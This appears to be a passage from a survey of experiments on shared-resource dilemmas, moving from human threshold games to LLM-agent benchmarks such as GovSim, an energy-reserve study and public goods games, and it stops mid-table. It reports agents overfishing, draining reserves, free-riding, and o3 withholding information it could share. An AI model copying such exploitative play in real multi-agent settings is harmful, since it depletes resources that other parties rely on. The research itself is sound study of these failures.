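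Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the €0.05 payment, the chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips, but no selfish player would pay €1 for an expensive one. Selfish players wouldn't buy cheap chips either if the group is below 100, because each chip then brings its buyer only €0.05. The only equilibrium is to buy nothing, so the players face a dilemma again.

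Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Each version had ten groups.

| What was uncertain | Average chips bought by group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Place of the threshold (100 to 200) | 77 | No group avoided catastrophe |
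| Both | 80 | No group avoided catastrophe |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. The theory predicts that players would buy nothing, but many bought exactly their ten cheap chips.

Players also kept their promises less often when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown one, average pledges were slightly higher, but about four in five players bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Groups that knew the threshold were still vulnerable to a single member. In each of the two that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

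### How precise a warning must be

The same payoffs show how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within the range is worth

15/w + 0.05

euros to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if w is less than about 16. With a range of 10, each player has a selfish reason to help the group reach the top of the range. With a range of 20, nobody does.

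Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 80 percent of groups in that experiment avoided catastrophe when the threshold was exactly 150 chips, and 40 percent did when it was between 145 and 155. No group did when the range was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide. So halving the range may achieve nothing if it is still too wide.

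Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning can help a group avoid failure when it starts out very uncertain about the threshold. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some of the uncertain groups learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

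To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted how many had paid at least $120. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent had, compared with 30 percent of those given no warning, 40 percent of those given the vague warning and 70 percent of those given the precise one. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance, but average payments in the last five rounds were clearly higher after the precise warning. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this would have cost just $22 per person.

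Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. The economist Diekert notes that uncertainty may make users of a resource more or less cautious, depending on how much they give up by being cautious and how far caution reduces the risk. *Dilemmas, coordination and defection* presents a more pessimistic model, in which uncertainty about a tipping point creates both a dilemma and a coordination problem. The game has two equilibria, both of which lead to overuse, and users may end up in the worse one.

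### When every use risks destruction

Some resources have no fixed threshold for collapse, but heavier use makes collapse more likely. In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992), people repeatedly drew on a shared resource. The more a group took in a round, the more likely the resource was to be destroyed, which ended the game.

A moderate risk of destroying a resource becomes serious when people take it every round. If the risk is 20 percent a round, the resource lasts five rounds on average and has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten.

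In one version, any use carried some risk of destroying the resource, and the risk at equilibrium was substantial. Groups destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. In another version, use was completely safe up to a limit, and staying within that limit was an equilibrium that earned close to the most the group could get. Some groups moved towards this safe equilibrium but didn't settle there. Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997) point out in *Governing a Groundwater Commons* that destruction occurred with just eight users.

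This result seems to conflict with the success of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, which also had a known safe level. Communication may explain much of the difference, because those groups could announce targets and pledges. Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated Walker and Gardner's experiment and again saw rapid destruction when people couldn't talk. When people could talk face to face, three of five groups stayed within the safe zone and the other two quickly destroyed the resource. Success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged in the discussion. Talking therefore doesn't guarantee success, though five groups are too few to estimate how often it works.

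The risk of damaging a shared resource can also lead people to take less from it, but still too much. In *The Opportunity Costs of Conservation with Deterministic and Probabilistic Degradation Externalities* (Blanco, Lopez and Walker, 2012), four people shared a fund of 100 tokens and could each take up to 25. Every token left in the fund was worth 0.5 to each of them. In the risky version, each token taken also added 1 percentage point to the chance that the fund would lose half its final value. People took less in this version, but not by enough to offset the expected damage.

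Blanco and colleagues' payoffs also show how overuse can encourage more overuse. In one condition, a token is worth 0.6 to whoever takes it. If nobody else takes any, the taker loses 0.5 from the fund and about 0.25 more in expected damage, so taking a token leaves them worse off. Once the group has taken more than 30 tokens, there is less left to protect, and a selfish player does best by taking as much as possible. It is an equilibrium for everyone to take nothing, and also for everyone to take as much as they can.

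### When the resource changes the game

The models so far mostly assume that agents plan ahead. Evolutionary models instead assume that a strategy spreads, through reproduction or imitation, when it earns more than the alternatives. If strategies also change the resource, they change which strategy earns more next.

Weitz and co-authors (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled this loop. Let n be the state of the resource, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full, and let x be the share of cooperators. The resource changes at the rate

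dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

Cooperators restore the resource and defectors damage it. The parameter θ is the amount one cooperator restores divided by the amount one defector damages. If θ is 2, each cooperator offsets two defectors, so the resource holds steady when a third of the population cooperates.

If defection has the higher payoff even when the resource is depleted, defectors take over and the resource stays depleted. If defection has the higher payoff when the resource is full but cooperation does when it is depleted, defectors spread and run the resource down, and then cooperators spread and restore it.

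Whether this cycle dies out depends on four differences in payoff. When the resource is depleted, let a be the advantage of cooperating with a defector and b the advantage of cooperating with another cooperator. When it is full, let e be the advantage of defecting against a cooperator and f the advantage of defecting against another defector. The swings shrink and the population settles down if

a × e > b × f

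This roughly means that each behaviour has its biggest advantage when it is rare. With a and e at 2, b and f at 1, and θ at 2, the population settles with a third of its members cooperating and the resource about 56 percent full. If the two products are equal, cooperation and the resource keep rising and falling by the same amount. If b × f is larger, the swings grow until the population alternates between nearly full cooperation with a rich resource and nearly full defection with a depleted one. An observer who measured such a population only once could mistake one phase of the cycle for a lasting success or collapse.

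The agents in that model have no memory of one another. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe et al., 2018) instead combines a changing resource with repeated play between the same players. In one version, two players stay in a rich game as long as both cooperate. If either defects, they move to a poorer game until both cooperate again.

Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 1.8 points in the rich game or 1.2 in the poor one. Both players repeat their last choice after a good result and switch after a bad one. If both cooperate in the rich game, each earns 0.8 a round, or 2.4 over three rounds. A player who defects once gets 1.8 in that round. In the next round they are in the poor game, and both defect and get nothing. In the third round both cooperate again, but they are still in the poor game and get only 0.2 each. The defector's total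 is 2.0, which is less than the 2.4 from cooperating in all three rounds.

If the game had stayed rich throughout, the third round would have brought 0.8 and the defector would have come out ahead with 2.6. Defecting also pays if the game is always poor. With benefits b₁ in the rich game and b₂ in the poor one, and a cost of c, a single defection fails to pay when

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c

provided that players value later rounds about as much as the current one. Hilbe and co-authors found that cooperation rates were much higher when players interacted repeatedly and their choices also affected the resource. Neither repeated play in a constant environment nor one-off encounters in a changing one produced similar rates.

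## Do AI agents preserve a degradable resource?

Self-interested agents can keep a regrowing stock healthy if they value later rounds and expect the others to hold back. Researchers first tested this in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In 2017, Pérolat and co-authors had such agents harvest apples from patches that stop regrowing once emptied. Melting Pot, a 2021 suite of multi-agent tests, includes a similar game called Commons Harvest. In the version used in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), a tree's regrowth depends on how many apples it still has, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears.

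Those learners could discover the rule by playing thousands of games, but an LLM agent usually gets a written description of the resource and has to work out the consequences before it has depleted anything.

### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, the best-known test for LLM agents. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. From a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each a month, or 50 in total, without shrinking the stock.

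Emptying this lake is a poor plan even for a selfish agent, as long as the others hold back. If four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth could take the remaining 60 and end the fishery, but it would get 120 by taking 10 tons a month for a year. Taking everything yields more only in the last few months, if the agent knows when the run ends. If it expects the others to empty the lake, it gains nothing by leaving fish for them.

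Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to pollute a river. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in self-play, with five runs per scenario. They recorded how many months the resource lasted and the share of runs that reached month 12, which they call the survival rate. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53 percent (8 of 15 runs). Most of the smaller models took nearly everything in the first month, before the agents had exchanged any messages.

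Newer models have replaced all of these, so the survival rates are weak evidence about current agents. The tests that changed the set-up are more useful. When the researchers removed the discussions for four of the better models, overuse rose by about 22 percent. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

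Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit. It may have worked because it made them think about the group, or because they no longer had to calculate the limit themselves.

### Newer models at the same lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with a few newer models and only a few runs of each. DeepSeek-V3 groups lasted all 12 months, and each agent caught an average of 119.4 tons, just under the sustainable maximum of 120. GPT-4o-mini groups collapsed after one month, in which each agent took exactly 20 tons. That was an equal share of the whole stock, but twice an equal share of what the lake could replace. With the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini agents reached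 the full 120 tons each.

Discussion could correct early overfishing if the lake survived long enough. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and every such group survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived. With three, the lake collapsed before any agent could make a proposal.

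Curvo and colleagues also turned the fishery into a shared house where trash builds up and the residents have to remove it, keeping the mathematics the same. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had all emptied the lake within two months, but all three kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake.

In a second replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Older models benefited greatly when the prompt stated the limits explicitly, while newer models handled implied limits better than older ones did.

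Recent models can still fail to preserve GovSim's resources when agents can't talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without messages on Qwen3.5-35B. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the lake lasted an average of 47 percent of the 12 rounds, the pasture 21 percent and the river 12 percent. A different prompt asked each agent to work out whether the others were using the same resource and how to divide it. This raised the average over the three scenarios from 27 to 85 percent. When the prompt left out the step of identifying the resource as contested, the average fell to 58 percent, because agents divided the resource's full capacity instead of the amount it could replace. GPT-4o-mini's agents had done the same with their 20 tons.

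Other groups of recent AI agents have preserved a similar resource without talking. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120. Each agent may take up to $30 per round, and what remains then doubles, up to a limit of $120. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the pool for 12 rounds in all five runs. This dilemma is milder than GovSim's because agents also earn points for what they leave in the pool. An agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it takes, and all four agents earn a quarter of a point each for every dollar left.

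That difference makes GovSim's efficiency score misleading here, because the score counts only what agents take. GPT-5's groups took all the pool could replace and got a perfect efficiency score, with a total payoff of 925. GPT-4o's groups took less, so their efficiency was 0.81, but their payoff was 1,052. A planner would take nothing and earn 1,440.

### A reserve that also wears out

The stock in GovSim's lake can always recover to 100 tons unless it collapses, but the energy reserve in the July 2026 work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues can wear out.

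Each of the four agents manages a household that produces and uses electricity. By day the household has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which the agent can store in the household's battery or contribute to the reserve. At night the household needs 10 kWh, but the agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. The household uses its battery first, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and imports the shortfall from the grid at a high cost. If all four agents store their whole surplus in their batteries and switch nothing off, each needs 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh in total.

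Each agent's assigned goal was to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included no instruction to preserve the reserve, but it did include a warning that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't exchange messages or see one another's choices, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. All four agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

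In the main test, the researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only how fast the reserve regrew. They describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio, which is demand divided by the maximum sustainable yield of a healthy reserve. The reserve could replace up to 13.75 kWh a day at a ratio of 0.8, 11 at 1.0, 10 at 1.1 and 9.17 at 1.2. Even at 1.2, the agents could have closed the gap between demand and supply if each had used about 0.46 kWh less a night.

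The main measure is the reserve gap. Let S be the stock at the end of a night and M half of current capacity, where regrowth peaks. The reserve gap is the average over all rounds of

max(0, (M − S) / M)

It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below M, and 1 if it ends every night empty. The table shows the average of ten runs for each model and ratio. For comparison, the last row shows the result of applying the study's equations to agents that always store all the surplus, switch nothing off, and draw whatever the battery can't cover.

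| Agents | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace what they needed and ran it down when it couldn't. The fixed rule produces the same threshold without any change in behaviour, so the threshold doesn't by itself show that scarcity made the agents greedier. Grok's results match the rule almost exactly, as do its early requests, which averaged 1.11 times the maximum sustainable yield over the first 12 rounds at a ratio of 1.2. Its agents apparently took only what they needed, but their combined need was more than the reserve could replace.

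The other two models behaved differently. GPT's agents seem to have held back a little, though not enough. Gemini's agents requested an average of 1.48 times the maximum sustainable yield, or about 13.6 kWh a night. They would have needed only 11 kWh if they had made full use of their batteries, so they must have stored less of their surplus than they could.

### Costs that arrive late

At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. By the end, 29 of the 30 groups had effectively emptied their reserve at least once. On average, this happened in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. After that, no group contributed enough to restore it.

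The second half of the run accounted for 93 to 99 percent of the electricity that the groups imported and at least 96 percent of deep-discharge stress, the total amount by which the reserve ended its nights below its safe floor. A 12-round test would have missed almost all of this harm. By round 24 the reserve had lost 4.9 to 7.2 kWh of its original 60 kWh capacity, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 kWh at a ratio of 1.0.

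The agents eventually cut their use. A group falls 110 kWh short over ten nights with an empty reserve, but Grok's groups imported only 28 kWh on average, so they must have covered most of the rest by switching off flexible demand. If each agent had instead switched off 0.46 kWh a night from the beginning, the group would have given up about 44 kWh over the whole run and kept a working reserve.

Increasing the reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 helped only Gemini, whose reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap changed from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither is a clear difference. Even with more effort, the average reserve fell below its most productive level for all three models.

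### Could patient, selfish agents have preserved the reserve?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to see whether the depletion was avoidable. In both, each agent contributes a fixed fraction of its surplus, switches off a fixed fraction of its flexible demand and requests a fixed fraction of its remaining need. Importing a kWh from the grid counts as twice as bad as switching off a kWh of demand. The planner benchmark applies one such policy to all four agents. With a discount factor of 0.95, its reserve gap is zero at every ratio, so the agents could have avoided the depletion.

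The other benchmark is an approximate equilibrium under open access. With a discount factor of 0.95, its gap is also zero at every ratio, so four selfish agents who were patient enough would have preserved the reserve because each would have needed it later. With a factor of 0.90, they deplete it, and the gap is 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2.

The real groups' gaps match those of selfish agents with discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92, and the researchers conclude that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers". However, the gaps at 0.90 are almost identical to those of the fixed rule, so a selfish agent with that discount factor evidently does best by never holding back. Agents that never hold back because they don't understand the reserve will therefore also look impatient.

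A further test makes impatience a less convincing explanation. The researchers made the reserve regrow much faster and raised demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193, but the real groups averaged between 0.630 and 0.717. Impatience could explain this only if the agents became much less patient when the reserve regrew faster. The fixed rule of never holding back gives a gap of about 0.72, very close to Grok's 0.717, and explains Grok's results in both cases.

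The benchmarks exclude plans that respond to the state of the reserve, and they assume an endless run, although the actual run stopped after 24 rounds. Neither limitation changes the finding that a sustainable policy existed.

In some tests, the shared resource alone can't sustain every agent. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents need a total of 35 units a round, while the lake's capacity declines on a fixed schedule. In the harshest case, the lake can eventually supply only 28 units a round, so losing one agent would not by itself be a failure of cooperation.

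### People and agents in the same orchard

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest. The orchard had six trees and up to 64 apples. A bot picked apples without restraint throughout each game. One to three times per game, each apple on a tree with more than one apple also had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of being removed. Groups played all nine combinations of frequency and probability, from mildest to harshest. Some people could talk by voice, and some LLM agents could exchange short messages. After each game, the LLM agents also answered 20 questions about the game and carried the lessons into the next game.

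The researchers scored how well each group maintained the apple supply, the number of trees, equality and regular access to food, compared with a common baseline. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is very low.

People scored high in nearly all conditions, whether or not they could talk. LLM agents that couldn't talk did much worse as the losses grew. Being able to talk helped the agents, especially in moderately difficult games, but they still scored lower than people. People and agents collected apples at about the same rate. Agents tended to take the last apple on a tree, while people left it, which is a likely reason agents scored lower.

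People also played a version that lasted four times as long and had slower regrowth, and about 60 percent of the trees were still standing at the end. The researchers didn't run this version with LLM agents, which had usually emptied the orchard within the 250 steps of the short version.

Some of the gap may come from how the agents perceived the orchard. People saw it on a screen, while GPT-4 received a text summary that software wrote from a map. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current agents would do. But it shows that the task was manageable, even with a neighbour that never restrained itself.

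### Why do agents deplete what they depend on?

Agents may misunderstand how the resource regrows, care too little about later rounds, pursue only their own gain, or fail to settle on a common limit. Any of these can deplete the resource, so we can't identify the cause from a falling stock alone. The useful experiments change one of these factors and keep the rest the same.

The evidence for misunderstanding is the most direct. Piatti and colleagues asked each model how much to harvest without any group interaction, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Accuracy on this question explained 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived, though this could mean only that stronger models do better at everything. The trash scenario is stronger evidence. It kept the mathematics of the fishery and changed only the story, yet several models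 went from collapse to full survival. Greed or impatience alone wouldn't explain this change. But the new story may also have changed the agents' motives, since people often share chores by taking turns and the models may have learned this from their training data.

The equal catches of 20 tons also look more like a mistake about regrowth than greed, because each agent took an equal share of the wrong total. However, when another agent questioned one GPT-4o-mini agent about its catch, it said it took 20 tons "because I thought it might help me get ahead". This explanation is weak evidence either way, because the agent gave it afterwards.

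In the energy study, the prompt itself may have caused some of the misunderstanding. It described the reserve as getting "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", but omitted that this is true only when the reserve is more than half full. It showed the day's expected inflow but no figures from earlier rounds, so agents couldn't tell that the inflow was falling. Agents also had no information about how much the others needed, so they had to assume that the others were in the same position to work out that demand exceeded supply.

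None of these experiments directly tests whether agents care too little about the future. To do that, researchers would have to vary only how long agents expect to use the resource or how much its later output matters to them. There is some evidence that agents can plan ahead. In another version of Borah's game, three agents choose first and a "king" may then take any amount of what remains. When GPT-4o and o3 groups preserved the pool to the end, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one, as a patient, selfish player would.

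The king experiment also shows that understanding the resource isn't always enough to preserve it. GPT-5's groups preserved the pool in all five runs when the agents had equal power. They also did so when one agent moved last but had the same $30 limit as the others. When that agent could take everything left, no group survived, and the pool lasted about four rounds on average. The regrowth rule was the same throughout, so GPT-5 could still understand it. The difference was in how much one agent could take, and perhaps in what the others expected it to take.

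In a more direct test of selfishness in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Groups survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without the newcomer. The newcomer hadn't seen the group's earlier discussions, so its goal may not explain the whole drop. In at least one run, the newcomer took a lot at first and then cut its harvest after the others objected.

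Removing GovSim's discussions tests more than coordination, because agents use them to agree on a limit and can also use them to tell a confused agent what the limit should be. The agents in Yuan and colleagues' study could do neither, yet with the right reasoning prompt they preserved the resource for most of the run. Agents that think alike can apparently reach a common limit without talking if each works it out correctly.

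Agents can also deplete a resource when they have no text to misread. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (*Kant-Q*, 2026) trained groups of up to 200 trial-and-error learners on GovSim's fishery. Each agent updated its estimates only after rounds in which all the agents happened to choose the same catch, so it learned what happens when everyone acts as it does. These groups sustained the fishery with equal catches, while groups using more conventional learning methods did worse. The method protects the fishery only if everyone follows it, because it has no defence against an agent that takes more.

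Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the agents drained the reserve because of limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal or a failure to coordinate. Letting a single agent run all four households would help narrow this down. If it still drained the reserve, neither selfishness nor a lack of coordination could explain the result. If it preserved the reserve, the agents' problem would be sharing it.

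## Are more capable agents better at sharing?

An agent can be more capable because it understands the resource better, predicts other agents better, learns faster from its rewards or pursues its own payoff more effectively. Any of these can improve the sharing of one resource and worsen the sharing of another.

Understanding how a shared resource works helps agents share it when restraint is in their interest. An agent that works out how GovSim's lake regrows has a reason to limit its catch if the others do. In the ten-player pool game, however, working out the payoffs gives an agent a reason to take as much as it can.

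Understanding can also make little difference when one agent controls the outcome. Borah gave six models 50 questions on each of four skills that the king game requires. All six were nearly perfect at calculating how the pool regrows. GPT-4o-mini got every question right on one of the other skills, yet its groups emptied the pool within one or two rounds. Survival was only weakly related to accuracy but was strongly negatively correlated with how much the most powerful agent took (−0.93, though across only six models).

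An agent that predicts others well can foresee that they will retaliate if it takes too much. But copies of a model may all make the same prediction, as when the warned drivers all expected one another to switch roads. Agents can also misjudge how alike they are. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that LLM agents generally cooperate more when told that a partner makes similar decisions, and that whether the similarity score is meaningful or arbitrary makes little difference.

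How learning from reward and pursuing one's own payoff affect sharing depends on which actions are rewarded. An agent that learns only from the current round's reward will take more whenever doing so increases that reward. A patient selfish agent would preserve the energy reserve but contribute nothing to a one-off public project.

### One-off games and reasoning models

In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared fund instead of taking from one. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave each of four players 100 points to keep or contribute. The game doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the players, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 trials, with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering).

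| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Model with reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

The first three rows compare separately trained models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The last row compares one model with thinking on and off, and shows by far the smallest relative drop. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and with 15 steps its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the steps may have changed its goal as well as how much it reasoned.

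When GPT-4o and o1 played repeatedly in mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, or benefiting from their contributions without making its own. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall, and GPT-4o agents contributed less as the game went on.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference over 15 rounds. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and could join either a group whose members could reward or fine one another or a group without that option. Each group's contributions grew by 60 percent before its members shared them equally. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

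Within one reasoning model, however, contributions rose with effort. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But its average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0. The high-effort payoff was below the 40 tokens that each agent would have received if nobody had contributed or used fines. Fines, each of which took three tokens from its target, also became more common relative to rewards. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the pattern is only suggestive.

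### Newer models in repeated games

Reasoning no longer distinguishes models that contribute from those that don't. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations on four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. In one-off games, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish option, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off. Only GPT-4o cooperated often. *CoopEval* told each agent to maximise its own points, so selfish play partly shows that the newer models followed instructions.

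The same models cooperated far more when they met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59. GPT-4o scored lowest in both settings, at −0.13 in one-off games and 0.50 in repeated ones. In the repeated games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.59 and 0.65. The margins of error overlap, but the newer models' selfishness in one-off games didn't prevent them from cooperating when cooperation benefited them.

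Some capable models withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent needed information that the others held, and could share its own while keeping it. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, compared with 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

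Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate ability from willingness. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests, o3 had to answer them and reached only 15 percent. O3-mini also fell to 17 percent in that condition, well below its ordinary score, so the automated requests may have changed the agents' behaviour. The information wasn't scarce, so the result isn't direct evidence about depletion, but it does show that a model can understand a shared goal and still fail to act on it.

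### Strategies that users copy

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models describe strategies in words, then turned the descriptions into programs. They sought 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies from each model for each of three games. Using programs let them inspect the strategies in advance and run groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 agents for 20 rounds without consulting a model every round.

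The first was a public goods game. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The third was a fishery, where an agent could take a restrained or an intensive catch. If everyone showed restraint, each agent got 2 units a round, or 40 in total. If everyone fished intensively, each got 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

In the fishery, only Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies reached the best possible result at every group size. But when most strategies were exploitative, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first.

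Part of this difference may arise because the older models failed to follow instructions. Mistral's collective and exploitative strategies were almost the same, so asking it for exploitative ones changed little. Reasoning was also not always harmful. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, produced the best outcome in the public goods game even when every strategy was meant to be exploitative.

Elaborate strategies could fail too. In groups of 16 or more, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the threshold game. Some of its strategies followed a schedule for contributing, although the prompt had ruled this out, and punished agents that broke the schedule.

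The researchers also simulated 512 users who could switch models and instructions. After each set of games, the 64 users with the highest payoffs kept their strategies. The rest copied other users, favouring those who had earned more, with a 10 percent chance of a random change. The table shows which kind of instruction the leading choice had at the end. This kind was the same in all 100 simulations of each case. The percentages show where the users' results fell between the worst group result (0 percent) and the best (100 percent).

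| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| Threshold | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| Fishery | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

The fishery rewards restraint in small groups partly because some of them will, by chance, contain only collective strategies. If half the users choose collective strategies, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will. One agent's overuse also depletes the stock less in a large group. If everyone else is restrained, a single intensive catch leaves the next round's stock about 16 percent below full in a group of four, but less than 1 percent below in a group of 64.

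These outcomes weren't all stable. Willis and colleagues stopped a simulation once one combination of model and instruction made up 75 percent of users, or after 200 generations. No simulation with groups of four reached 75 percent. With groups of 64, all the public goods simulations reached it, but only 4 of the 100 fishery simulations did.

Copying what scores well doesn't always favour selfish agents. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games between two or three agents, a similar process raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. In small groups that meet repeatedly, restraint can raise an agent's own score, whereas a single agent in a group of 64 has little influence on what the others do.

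### Seven agents and a limited capacity

Congestible resources create a different problem, because agents may need to make different choices even when they want the same outcome. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents each decided every round whether to request a resource with capacity C, which ranged from 1 to 6. If no more than C agents requested it, they scored +1 and the others scored −1. If more than C did, they scored −1 and the others scored +1.

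The agents used small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. The models didn't choose actions or know the capacity. Each read a list of digits showing how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside software added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C to get q, the predicted chance that demand would fit. The agent then made a request with probability

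pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, each with probability C/7 of a request |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
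| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt to rewards |
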